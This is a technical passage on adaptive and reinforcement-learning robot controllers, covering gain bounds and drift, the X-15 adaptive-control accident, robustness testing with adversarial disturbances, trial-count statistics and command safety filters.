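The bound in these simulations is a gradual form of projection, which keeps gains within a permitted range. Hussain and colleagues set the limit at 16.7. Between 15 and 16.7, they multiply every upward update by

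(16.7² − θ²) / (16.7² − 15²)

This factor falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the gain approaches the limit. It doesn't change downward updates. The gain can't exceed 16.7, however the plant behaves. The researchers also prove that all the other signals stay bounded for a class of neglected dynamics that includes this example.

Choosing 16.7, however, required knowing the neglected dynamics. A builder who doesn't know them should set the bound near the gains the robot is likely to need. Here a bound of 5 would allow five times the correct gain and still be less than a third of the real limit.

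Control can be poor even when signals stay bounded. When Hussain and colleagues held the command at 10, the gain moved in and out of the region near its bound indefinitely. In another simulation, a one-second pulse of 12 drove the gain into that region, and it stayed there after the command returned to zero. A brief disturbance can therefore leave a loop permanently close to instability even though the robot appears steady.

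### Drift while the robot does little

A gain can also climb when there is no command at all. Suppose the desired output in the previous example is zero. The reference model then stays at zero, e equals x, and the rule becomes

rate of change of θ = γ × x²

The update can never be negative, and because sensors are noisy, the measured x is never exactly zero. With a typical noise level of 0.01 and γ at 10, the gain rises by about 0.001 per second, so it would go from 1 to the limit of 17 in about four and a half hours while the machine stood still. Engineers can prevent this drift with a dead zone, which stops the updates whenever the error is small.

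The underlying problem is that a resting robot produces little information about its dynamics. Suppose the friction torque in a joint is b × speed + c, and the joint always turns at 1 radian per second against a friction of 5 newton-metres. The data fit b = 2 and c = 3, but also b = 5 and c = 0. At 2 radians per second, the first pair gives 7 newton-metres and the second gives 10. Only movement at another speed can show which pair is right.

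The formal requirement is persistent excitation. If φ is the list of signals that the unknown parameters multiply, here the speed and the constant 1, then over every time window of some fixed length

∫ φφᵀ dt ≥ α × I

for some positive number α, where I is the identity matrix. In words, the signals must keep varying in enough independent ways to determine every parameter. At constant speed, φ always points in the same direction, so the condition fails.

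Exciting the robot can interfere with its job. For example, an arm holding a full cup shouldn't shake it to measure friction. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace this conflict to Feldbaum's 1960 work on "dual control", which required a controller to probe the system and act cautiously at the same time. According to Vernade and colleagues, many adaptive controllers track well without persistent excitation because they learn only what the current task requires. Good tracking is therefore weak evidence that the gains are right, since they may suit only the movements the robot has been making. A new movement can suddenly expose the error.

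### The X-15 accident

The most serious known failure of an adaptive controller happened in an X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft. One of the three X-15s built had an adaptive control system called the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system raised the gain until the loop was on the verge of instability and began a small oscillation, then adjusted the gain to keep that oscillation below a preset size. This let it adapt to changes in air density without measuring density.

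The system flew 65 times. NASA considered it better than the other two aircraft's fixed-gain systems for re-entry and flight outside the atmosphere. Electronic components failed on several flights, and the pilots usually didn't notice because the remaining channel raised its gain to compensate.

However, the oscillation was not always a reliable guide to the gain. The mechanical linkage had some play, so even an excessive gain produced no oscillation when the aircraft was barely moving, and the gain drifted above the stability limit. The controls then shook briefly when a larger motion took up the play. NASA's engineers reduced this shaking by slowing the servos and making the gain drop faster.

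Large commands made the problem more dangerous. They saturated the electronics, which masked the oscillation, so the system raised the gain. Once the growing oscillation reached the control surfaces' maximum speed of 26 degrees per second, it sustained itself. Pitch and roll shared the tail surfaces, so a saturated pitch loop left no capacity for roll control, and on two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. Electrical noise, by contrast, drove the gains too low.

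On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams died when his X-15 broke up. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the motor of a wingtip experiment began arcing a minute after launch and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams had no reliable control during that time, and the aircraft drifted off its heading. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* places the loss of control at 230,000 feet, at nearly five times the speed of sound.

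The aircraft spun for about half a minute, then came out of the spin in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system began oscillating, driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. The 1971 account puts slightly more weight on the loss of damping, which let the motions left over from the spin continue until they exceeded the structure's limits.

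The adaptive system therefore didn't start the accident, but it probably removed the chance of recovery after the spin. Barshi and colleagues also blame the experiment's lack of environmental testing and an attitude display that showed different quantities in different modes. Ground controllers had evidence of malfunctions but told Adams he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin. The researchers think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the controllers had aborted it, and that Adams would probably have prevented the final oscillation if he had disengaged the adaptive system when he switched to manual control.

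Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, later used a detailed model of the original controller to reproduce the circumstances of the failure in simulation. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the accident the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

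The engineers had known about the oscillation for years and, according to a NASA article (2015), considered it benign within its own subsystem. It became deadly in combination with other failures. In the same article, Orr warns that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed it, and recommends simple mathematical analysis as well.

NASA still pursued adaptation afterwards, adding an adaptive layer to a fixed-gain controller for its Space Launch System rocket. The layer raises the controller's response when the tracking error is excessive and lowers it when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013, NASA tested the layer on an F/A-18 jet in more than 100 simulated launch trajectories.

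### What carries over to reinforcement learning

A policy that changes gains at every step is effectively a gain scheduler, as Lawrence and colleagues point out, and has the same stability complications. A policy that only moves the target can cause the same complications. With the stiffness fixed at 100, placing the target at −3x produces a force of 100 × (−3x − x) = −400x, as if the stiffness were 400. If the policy moves the target this way only when the hand is returning, the swings grow as before.

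Reinforcement learning can run into the same problem as the Rohrs example when the simulator leaves out some of the real machine's dynamics. Suppose a policy's command is a gain times the tracking error, and the reward penalises only that error. In a simulator that contains only the plant 2/(s + 1), a higher gain scores better, as long as the time steps are short enough. Training could easily settle on a gain of 30, although the real machine becomes unstable above 17.03. A simulator that includes motor lag and delay gives such a gain a bad score, and penalising rapidly changing commands can also help.

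Uninformative data is also a problem for reinforcement learning. Vernade and colleagues compare the random variation that a learner adds to its actions with persistent excitation, since both are meant to produce informative data. They describe exploration that is simultaneously efficient, safe and stable as an open problem. Without exploration, a robot that fine-tunes during a week with few disturbances gathers many examples of standing still and few of recovering from a push.

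Actor-critic learning adds a danger of its own, because the critic learns partly from its own estimates. A critic with a single weight w is enough to show how this can go wrong. It estimates the value of one situation as w and of another as 2w. The first situation always leads to the second, the second ends the run, and no step earns any reward, so the correct w is zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount of 0.99, an update on the first situation gives

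new w = w + 0.1 × (0.99 × 2w − w) = 1.098w

The update is meant to move the first estimate closer to the second, but both depend on w, so the second moves away twice as fast. After 50 such updates, w grows from 1 to 107. An update on the second situation multiplies w by 0.6, so these updates correct the error if they happen often enough. But if the first situation comes up six times as often, w still grows by about 5% per round of seven updates.

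Real critics have many more weights, but they can also diverge. Vernade and colleagues add that many algorithms learn from randomly sampled past experience, which contains a different mix of situations from the one the current policy meets. This biases the policy's gradient and can lead to a poor final policy, although some evidence suggests that large networks suffer less. SAC uses two critics to limit overestimation and a slowly changing copy of the critic to steady the updates. These measures help in practice but don't provide a guarantee.

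A diverging critic can quickly affect the motors. Lawrence and colleagues' PID method adjusts the gains along the slope of the critic's estimate. If that slope has the wrong sign, each update makes the controller worse, though the critic may still predict an improvement.

Even with an accurate critic, the robot may try unstable policies while it learns, because the usual objective doesn't cover behaviour during learning. The objective is also an average. A policy that scores 100 in 99 runs and 0 in one run where it becomes unstable averages 99, so it ranks above a policy that always scores 98. Annaswamy and Fradkov identify this averaging over disturbances as a main reason why stability proofs for reinforcement learning are difficult. Some safe-learning methods guarantee that the robot respects certain constraints during training, but standard SAC doesn't.

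### Signs in the log

Many of these problems show up in the log before the robot fails, if it records the gains, the commands before and after limits are applied, and the critic's estimates as well as the tracking error.

| What the log shows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A gain rises although the load and task haven't changed | Noise or neglected dynamics are driving the update |
| A gain stays at its bound | The update is still pushing upwards, perhaps because the model is wrong |
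| Commands reverse rapidly while the target is still (chatter) | The gain is too high for the loop's delay, or the sensor is noisy |
| Each swing is larger than the one before | The loop is already unstable |
| Gains rise and fall in time with the swings | The changes may be adding energy |
| Commands often reach the motors' limits | Saturation may be hiding the effect of the gains |
| The critic's estimates keep rising but the rewards don't | The critic may be diverging |

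A builder can check some of these with simple arithmetic. For a joint whose stiffness changes, adding up ½ × (change in stiffness) × (distance from target)² over a swing gives the energy those changes added. If the total is repeatedly positive and comparable to the energy damping removes, the learner is changing the stiffness at the wrong moments. A builder can also check the critic's value estimates against an upper limit. If the reward per step cannot exceed 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, no true value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so an estimate of 500 must be wrong.

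When swings are growing, freezing the gains in a supported test helps find the cause. If the swings then die away, the changes in the gains were making them grow. If they keep growing, the loop is unstable at those fixed gains.

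## Testing whether the robot has become more robust

A builder should decide how to test robustness before running the tests, because anyone who sees the results first can usually find a payload, an error measure or a weak competing controller that makes the learned controller look good. The builder first lists the changes the robot must withstand, then defines failure and chooses the controllers to compare. Next, the builder tests the robot inside and beyond the training range, searches for worst cases and calculates how strong a conclusion the number of trials can support.

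### Naming the changes and defining failure

A claim that the controller copes with varying loads can be tested only if it specifies how the load varies. For the example joint, the claim could be that the controller copes when the inertia jumps from 1 to 4 kg·m² during a movement, stays there for a minute and drops back to 1, with a delay of up to 10 milliseconds throughout. The timing matters because an adaptive controller needs time to respond, and the drop is included because the controller may fail to lower its gains again. Some runs also need to be long, since adaptation can take more than 20 minutes to push a gain to its limit.

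Tests should define failure so that a sensor can detect it. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot fails as soon as any corner of its torso is less than 10 cm above the ground. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a test procedure for robots that grasp objects, sets five limits in advance. The robot must succeed in at least 92% of grasps, drop at most 3% of objects, and not collide with anything. Compared with a baseline controller, it may take at most 10% longer and miss at most 20% more grasps. A policy has to meet all five limits, so it can't make up for a collision by working faster. The last two limits are easier to meet if the baseline controller is poor.

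The failure count should include runs that a team refuses to attempt, such as the payload flights of the drone that oscillated too badly to fly. The definition of failure should also include not doing the job, because a robot that stays upright by crouching on its knees would pass a test that counts only falls.

### Baselines that could win

Changing the fixed gains from 100 and 20 to 100 and 40 is enough to stop the loaded example joint from overshooting. A fair test of a learner that also stops the overshoot would therefore compare it with the new gains rather than the original ones, and would include whether the learner makes the empty joint faster.

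In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) examined how drone studies compare reinforcement learning with conventional control. They found that the learned controller often has three advantages. It trains on the score used in the test, it trains on the same kind of flight, and it receives the upcoming part of the path. The conventional controller's gains are often hand-tuned for hovering.

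Kunapuli and colleagues removed these differences in simulation. An automatic search tuned the conventional controller's eight fixed gains with the same reward and curved paths as the learned controller, and both controllers received the next ten points of the path. Across 1,000 flights with a plain quadrotor, the learned controller's average reward was 14.2 out of 15 and the conventional controller's was 13.4. With an arm attached to the drone, the learned controller averaged 13.6 and the conventional one 13.8. The learned controller corrected large initial errors faster but left a small offset, while the conventional one eventually removed the error completely.

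The faster correction helped the drone with the arm catch balls when it had little time. With 0.79 seconds to get there, the learned controller caught 65% of the balls and the fixed one 30%. With about two seconds, they caught 99% and 97%. Against a well-tuned baseline, the case for learning is therefore limited to tasks that need the faster correction.

Comparing the robot with a fixed-gain controller can't show whether adapting required reinforcement learning. That takes a comparison with a conventional adaptive controller. Wafi (2026), in *On the Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Control for Linear Systems*, makes this comparison under difficult conditions, though on a simulated system with two state variables and not on a robot. The controller's commands passed through a channel that rounded them coarsely and lost some of them. The system was also unstable, with oscillations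 that grew by about 22% per step without control. Partway through each run, Wafi switched to a version in which they grew by 41%.

The learned controller used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic algorithm. It trained only on the original system, with the rounding but without lost commands. The adaptive controller adjusted its gain by comparison with a stable reference, as in model-reference adaptive control. It used acknowledgement messages to check whether each command had arrived. If a command was lost, it left the gain unchanged, because the gain had not affected what happened next.

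On the system it had trained on, the learned controller responded faster and damped oscillations better. But the adaptive controller was more robust when commands went missing, and it withstood much larger switches. Wafi varied a parameter α. Without control, the oscillations grow by a factor of √α per step. The learned controller kept the system stable up to an α of 2 (a growth factor of 1.4) and the adaptive one up to 18 (a factor of 4.2). An adaptive controller without the rounding was still stable at 20, the highest value tested, so its limit is a factor of at least 4.5.

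The comparison was uneven because only the adaptive controller received the acknowledgements, and the learned one had fixed weights, no memory and no randomised training. Wafi's result is therefore little evidence about a policy that adapts from history, like RAPTOR's. It does show how strong a conventional method can be on the kind of problem it was designed for, which researchers can't find out by comparing a policy only with fixed gains.

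It takes little extra work to add a comparison with the same learned controller with its adaptation switched off. When He and Deng did this with their insertion policy, they found that most of the benefit did not come from the adaptation.

### When a percentage misleads

*Adaptive PID Control for Robotic Systems via Hierarchical Meta-Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2025) uses a neural network to predict starting gains from a robot's physical properties, then a PPO policy to rescale the gains while the robot moves. Wu and Yu tested this on a simulated Franka arm with five kinds of disturbance. In the hardest one, which combined a changing payload with wrong mass, inertia and friction, the policy reduced the mean error by 6.4%, from 88.00 to 82.37 degrees.

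An arm that is 82 degrees off target is not under control in any useful sense. The joints had to follow sine waves with amplitudes of 11 to 46 degrees. A joint that stayed at the centre of the largest wave would have a mean error of about 29 degrees, so by this measure both versions did worse than they would have by staying still.

However, the numbers in the table may not all measure the same thing. Its averages, 49.09 and 44.59 degrees, don't match its rows. They would match if the errors in the undisturbed row were about 28.7 and 24.9 degrees instead of 7.51 and 6.26. Those larger values are close to the study's figures for the combined error of all nine joints. If the disturbed rows also combine the joints, 82 degrees would be roughly 27 degrees per joint, which is still more than the error from holding still on a typical wave.

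The results also depend on the seed, which fixes a program's random choices, such as the paths and the timing of disturbances. The table comes from seed 51, which Wu and Yu describe as close to the median. Its average improvement was 10.0%, while the average across all 100 test seeds was 4.81%, with a standard deviation of 1.64. If both figures measure the same thing, seed 51 is more than three standard deviations above the mean. All 100 tests also used the result of a single training run, so they don't show how a second run would have turned out.

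Finally, Wu and Yu list a hand-tuned PID controller and an optimised one as baselines, but the results tables include neither and compare the policy only with the network's starting gains. Without disturbances, nearly all the improvement came from one shoulder joint, whose error fell from 12.36 to 2.42 degrees. On a simulated four-legged robot, where no joint stood out in this way, the average error was 5.91 degrees both with and without the policy. The policy may have corrected one bad set of starting gains, which ordinary tuning might also have done.

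A builder can avoid being misled by putting the absolute error and the permitted error next to every percentage. If the job tolerates an error of 5 degrees, a robot whose error falls from 88 to 82 degrees still fails.

### Inside the training range and beyond it

Testing should start inside the range used for training, including its corners, where several properties are extreme at once. If a designer draws three properties independently and uniformly, all three are in their top tenth in only one training run in a thousand. Training may therefore include very few cases that combine a heavy load, a weak motor and a slippery floor, although each value is within its range. He and Deng's insertion policy handled several changes one at a time but failed every trial that combined the most demanding ones.

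After that, the builder raises one property at a time until the robot fails. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) describes such a sweep for a two-legged robot. The researchers applied constant forces from −30 to 30 newtons in steps of 5, from different directions, and measured how long the robot stayed up, to a maximum of ten seconds. Modelling the closed linkages in the robot's legs raised the average time upright from about 4.8 to 8.5 seconds, before any training against an adversary. Because of the ten-second limit, the measure can't separate the best policies from those that are merely good.

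Varying a simulator's parameters can miss problems caused by effects that the simulator leaves out. When Kunapuli and colleagues varied a drone's mass, inertia and thrust by up to 20%, the learned controller lost less reward (from 14.2 to 13.3) than the fixed one (from 13.4 to 12.0). They then took controllers prepared in a simulator with idealised motors and tested them on a drone whose motors lagged and had limits. The learned controller coped far worse than the fixed one with this change. Its position error was 0.86 metres, compared with 0.16 metres for one trained with realistic motors. The fixed controller's error was 0.23 metres, compared with 0.18 metres after tuning with realistic motors.

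*ROBOGATE* concentrates its trials near the failure boundary, which it defines as the conditions under which the robot succeeds half the time. This efficiently maps where performance collapses, but the permitted operating range has to end well before that boundary. A builder who can accept one failure in a hundred needs to find the conditions under which the robot fails that often, and testing each point on that boundary takes hundreds of trials.

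### Searching for the worst case

Random pushes rarely come in a sequence that would topple a robot. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a separate policy, called an adversary, to find such sequences. They first tested a simple walking policy on a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot, with pushes of up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. Four standard tests, including constant pushes, repeated random pushes and short impacts, caused no failure in 1,000 trials. The adversary made the robot fall every time under the same force limit. Shi and colleagues also gave 100 volunteers with a robotics background five minutes each to knock the robot over with joysticks. Three succeeded, although the volunteers could also change the robot's commanded speed.

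The search uses ordinary reinforcement learning, with the walking policy frozen and treated as part of the simulated world. At each step the adversary receives the same observations as the walking policy and chooses a disturbance. It loses a point for every step the robot survives, and earns small bonuses when the robot tilts, shakes or exceeds its torque limits. The bonuses matter because falls are too rare at first to learn from. Such an adversary tends to flip between its extreme values, which real sensor errors seldom do, so Shi and colleagues added a penalty that keeps its output smooth.

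The main target was a much stronger walking policy, which robots had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in tunnels and caves. The adversary could change the commanded speed by up to 0.5 metres per second and the turning rate by up to 0.5 radians per second. It could also falsify the estimated orientation of the body by up to 3 degrees and push the feet with up to 15 newtons. Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds. None of the three kinds of disturbance toppled the robot on its own, but any two together did.

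On the real robot, the team changed only the commands and the orientation estimate, because they couldn't reproduce the forces accurately. The robot stayed up with orientation errors of up to 2 degrees but lost its balance on flat ground with errors of up to 3 degrees, and a safety stop ended the test before it hit the floor. Both results matched the simulation. An error of 3 degrees is realistic. When Shi and colleagues compared the robot's orientation estimate with motion capture on a flat indoor floor, the two sometimes differed by almost that much.

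They then continued training the walking policy in simulation, replacing the usual random disturbances with the adversary in 5% of cases. A new adversary couldn't topple the robot under the retrained policy, even with orientation errors of 5 degrees. The real robot also withstood these attacks while an operator pushed it, and kept its footing on a wet whiteboard where it had quickly lost its balance under the original policy. Retraining changed the error in following speed commands by less than 0.01 metres per second on every terrain, so it had little effect on performance on ordinary ground.

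Retraining repairs the weaknesses that the adversary found. In a smaller experiment, Shi and colleagues let the first adversary push sideways in only one direction. After retraining, a second adversary succeeded by pushing the other way. The builder therefore has to search again after every repair, running several searches with different rewards because each one tends to settle on a single attack. Even then, a failed search doesn't prove that no attack exists. Shi and colleagues didn't attack the policy's 208 terrain-height readings, which might be another weak point.

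The same tool can produce a robustness score. The builder lowers the adversary's limits until the robot stops falling, and records the smallest limits that still make it fall. A controller that fails under 60-newton pushes is less robust than one that withstands 90-newton pushes, provided both searches were equally thorough.

### Later adversaries

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, extended the idea to the Unitree G1. Their adversary could distort sensor readings, actions and torques and multiply the gains of the PD loops, so it covers some of the faults that a gain-tuning learner might cause. The adversary was penalized for every step on which it attacked, so it learned not to attack on flat ground and to attack as the robot started up a flight of stairs.

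In simulation, a policy trained with domain randomisation succeeded in 94.4% of runs under random disturbances but in none under an adversary whose disturbances had the same limits. A policy trained against the adversary succeeded in 97.4% of runs under random disturbances and 95.7% under the adversary. Training against an adversary that attacked at every step was less useful, because the walking policy became overcautious and performed worse on undisturbed ground.

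On the real humanoid, each policy made 20 attempts on each of five terrains. The randomised policy succeeded in 64 of its 100 attempts and the adversarially trained one in 90. On stairs, the randomised policy succeeded 9 times and the adversarially trained one 17 times.

A policy may learn to resist only the adversary it trained with. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) checks for this by freezing the finished policy and training a worst-case adversary against it. It does this in simulation for five training runs, which also shows how much the result depends on chance.

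Another 2026 comparison shows that the size of a push doesn't fully describe a test. In *SafeMind* (2026), a controller for four-legged robots survived 50-newton pushes in all 200 test episodes. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* also used forces of at most 50 newtons, but a trained adversary chose where on the torso to apply them and in which direction. One safety filter, which intervened only at the last moment, kept its simulated robot safe in 38% of runs. These results don't rank the controllers, which differ, but a claim that a robot "withstands 50 newtons" could refer to either test.

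A worst case may be so improbable that it should not decide the design. Adaptive stress testing, described in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026), therefore searches for likely failures. Formal verification instead tries to cover every disturbance up to a given size. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues pass a whole set of possible inputs through the network during training and penalise a large spread of outputs. Verification tools could then certify the trained controllers for input errors up to nine times larger than with standard reinforcement learning.

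### How many trials are enough

If a robot fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%. For 30 trials,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

so a robot that completed 30 trials without failing may still fail almost once in ten. To show a rate below 1%, the builder needs

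n ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.99) = 298.1

which means 299 clean trials. For quick estimates, 3/n is close enough. The table gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

| Trials | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

A single failure in 299 trials is therefore enough to miss the 1% target. To allow for one failure, the builder would have to choose a total of 473 trials in advance.

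*CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same kind of exact limit and sets the acceptable failure rate separately from the confidence level. The acceptable failure rate depends on how serious a failure would be, while the confidence level is how sure the builder wants to be about the estimate. Calling a robot "95% reliable" is ambiguous because the 95% could be either its success rate or the confidence level.

*SafeMind* completed 200 episodes per disturbance without a failure, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5% for each. That is clearly better than the 3–8% of its conventional rivals. Hardware tests rarely include this many trials. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), practical constraints often limit evaluations in robot manipulation to between 10 and 60 trials, so even a perfect record usually can't rule out a failure rate of 5%. Likewise, Rapid Motor Adaptation's failure-free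 field trials don't show that its failure rate is zero.

These limits apply only to the conditions the trials were drawn from. The simulated ANYmal's 1,000 push tests without a failure support a failure rate below 0.3% for those random pushes. They don't limit the failure rate under the adversary's pushes, which toppled the same robot every time.

The calculation also assumes independent trials, but a robot that adapts can carry gains or memory from one trial into the next. A warm motor can also affect the next trial. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which robots do one job after another without a reset, makes the general point that the analysis must treat each run as the unit or account for the dependence between its jobs. Suppose a robot does 30 jobs in each of ten runs and never fails. Treating the jobs as 300 independent trials would put the failure rate below 1%. But if the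 jobs in each run all succeed or all fail together, there are only ten independent trials, and the upper limit is 26%. A builder can reset the gains and memory between trials, but should then run separate long tests in which they carry over, as they will when the robot is in use.

The trial count also restarts whenever the controller changes. If fine-tuning updates the weights after trial 150, the first 150 trials tested a different policy. Evaluators can instead test the whole learning procedure, counting each complete training session as one trial.

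Comparing two controllers can take hundreds of trials. A controller that succeeds in all 10 of its trials may still have a true success rate as low as 72%, according to the intervals in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026). For a success rate near 50%, *RoboLab* (2026) puts the uncertainty at about ±30 percentage points with 10 trials and ±10 points with 100. A builder needs about 356 trials of each controller to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 60% and 70%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. *Physical AI* warns that such a difference may be noise with 20 trials.

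In Zhang and colleagues' humanoid trials, the two policies succeeded 9 and 17 times on stairs, and 16 and 19 times on grass. If the policies were equally good, a difference as large as the one on stairs would occur about 2% of the time, and one as large as the one on grass about a third of the time. The grass result alone is therefore weak evidence that the training helped, and the case for the method rests on the results from all five terrains together.

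It helps to test both controllers from the same starting conditions. Only the starts where their results differ then provide evidence about which is better. In Liu and colleagues' book-insertion test, 13 of the 15 differences favoured the learned correction. If the two controllers were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 0.7% of the time. Thirty starts were enough to detect the improvement because it was large.

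Graded scores can save more hardware time. Recording that a peg stopped 2 mm short gives the builder more information than recording a failure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a difference that takes 80 trials to establish from successes and failures, but 18 from a continuous score. This saving applies to comparisons and doesn't reduce the number of trials without a fall needed to show that falls are rare. Sequential tests, which set rules for stopping early, can reduce the number of trials further. Stopping an ordinary test as soon as the result looks good makes false positives more common.

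### Matching tests to causes

A failure count shows that something is wrong without showing what. Three common causes call for different tests.

| Cause | Test that exposes it | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen conditions | Raise each property beyond its training range, combine properties, and add missing effects such as motor lag | A controller trained or tuned for that condition succeeds |
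| Wrong state estimates | Leave the robot unchanged and falsify its estimates by realistic amounts | The failure disappears in simulation when the controller receives the true state |
| A reward that favours unwanted behaviour | Measure what the reward leaves out, under disturbances as well as in normal conditions | The reward stays high while the robot does the job badly |

Kunapuli and colleagues' drone illustrates the confirmation in the first row. Its controller failed with realistic motors but did well once its training included them, so the training conditions, rather than a limit of the method, caused the failure.

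Adding independent noise to every reading is too easy a test of whether a controller can handle wrong state estimates. A policy that averages 50 readings reduces independent errors of 3 degrees to about 0.4 degrees, but averaging does not reduce a constant error of 3 degrees. The builder should record how the robot's estimates differ from motion capture and feed errors with the same pattern into the controller. The recordings should include slippery ground and shoves, because estimation errors tend to grow in those conditions, when the robot most needs a correct estimate.

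Reward problems are harder to notice because the score looks fine. For example, *ControlHarbor* (2026) is a benchmark in which AI coding agents design controllers for simulated robots. On a two-legged walker, a controller designed to match the speed of a reinforcement learning policy fell under all four kinds of disturbance, while an older controller that scored only 69% as much withstood them all. The objective was speed alone. On the same walker, reinforcement learning with domain randomisation passed the robustness test but at a lower speed. On a one-legged hopper it failed the robustness test, while the agents' conventional designs passed in six of nine sessions.

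An adversary used to test robustness can miss falls if its reward is badly chosen. Shi and colleagues first used the negative of the walking policy's reward, and the adversary never made the robot fall. A fall ended the run with a reward of zero, whereas a robot that kept walking badly kept collecting penalties. If the robot loses 1 point per step for walking badly, the adversary gains 100 points from 100 more steps and nothing from a fall. A builder who saw no falls in this test could have concluded that the robot was safe. A walking policy trained on such penalties has an incentive to fall early, because a fall ends them. Counting falls separately from the reward would expose both problems.

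## Limiting and supervising a controller that adapts

Tests cover a finite list of conditions, and a robot in service will eventually encounter one that wasn't tested, so the builder needs safeguards that work while the robot runs. Limits on the gains apply before a bad setting reaches the feedback loop. A filter then checks each command, and a monitor tracks the resulting motion and switches to a fallback controller if necessary. Between runs, the builder can restore an earlier version of the controller.

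### Bounds on gains and on their speed

Projection keeps a gain inside a permitted range, but the 1 kg robot hand became unstable while switching between two stiffnesses that were both permitted. Limiting how fast the stiffness rises prevents this. The quantity W, which gave the hand's minimum holding time, falls at 2W per second while the stiffness k is constant. A rise in k adds ½ × (rate of change of k) × x² per second to W, where x is the distance from the target. W still falls as long as k rises more slowly than 2 × (k − 1) per second.

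At a stiffness of 100 N/m, that allows 198 N/m per second. A limit of 190 N/m per second is therefore safe over the whole range, and the hand needs about 1.6 seconds to stiffen from 100 to 400 N/m. Reductions in stiffness need no limit because they never add energy, so a robot can lower its gains quickly, as it should after putting down a load. But the limit on increases depends on the mass, and it drops to about 50 N/m per second for a total of 4 kg.

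An energy tank, which Zhang and colleagues describe in their survey of safe learning for contact tasks, limits energy directly. In a common design, the controller keeps a running tally of the energy that damping removes, and may raise the stiffness only if the tally is at least as large as the energy this would add. In the hand's unstable pattern, each rise in stiffness added more energy than damping removed, so a tank that started empty would block the first rise. The calculation doesn't use the mass, so it stays valid when the load changes.

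### A filter on every command

Even with well-chosen gains, a policy can steer a joint into its end stop. A filter between the controller and the motors can prevent this, often using a control barrier function, which is a function of the robot's state that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary of safety. The filter passes any command that keeps the function's value from falling too fast and replaces any other command with the nearest acceptable one. The permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero at the boundary.

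Suppose a joint moves towards its end stop at speed v, with distance d left, and its motor can brake at a rate b. It needs v²/(2b) to stop, so a suitable barrier function is

h = d − v²/(2b)

The filter requires h to change at a rate of at least −α × h, where α sets how late it may intervene. Differentiating h turns this into a limit on the joint's acceleration:

acceleration ≤ b × (α × h / v − 1)

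The table applies this to a joint that moves at 2 radians per second and can brake at 10 radians per second squared, with α set to 5 per second.

| Distance left (rad) | h | Highest permitted acceleration (rad/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −5 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −10 |

The joint can accelerate freely when it is one radian from the stop, but at 0.2 radians it must brake with full force because it needs exactly that distance to halt.

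That distance is accurate only if the value of b is. If a load quadruples the inertia, the same motor torque brakes the joint at 2.5 radians per second squared, and stopping takes 0.8 radians. If the loaded joint is still moving at 2 radians per second with 0.2 radians left, full braking only slows it to 1.73 radians per second before it hits the stop. It then has 6 joules of kinetic energy, three times what the empty joint has at full speed. The barrier function stays at or above zero until braking has to begin, so the problem can't be detected from the filter's own values before then.

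The builder can assume the worst case and set b to 2.5 permanently. This covers every load up to the heaviest but slows the empty joint. With 0.2 radians left, the joint is limited to 1 radian per second instead of 2. Alternatively, the filter can update b from an estimate of the load, which preserves the speed but makes safety depend on the estimator. I expect most builders will want to assume the worst case after every grasp, then raise b once the estimate has settled. The filter must also allow for delay, since a joint moving at 2 radians per second travels 0.1 radians in 50 milliseconds.

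Contact makes the filter harder to design. Zhang and colleagues point out that a single barrier or Lyapunov function often stops being valid when a robot switches between free motion, impact, sticking and sliding. The filter may then need a separate function for each kind of contact and a way to tell which one applies.

### A supervisor with a baseline controller

A monitor can catch problems that the filter's model leaves out, because it measures what the robot actually does. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Lakhani, Chowdhury and Lu, 2021) describes an early supervisor of this kind from process control, tested only in simulation on a slow process with a ten-second delay.

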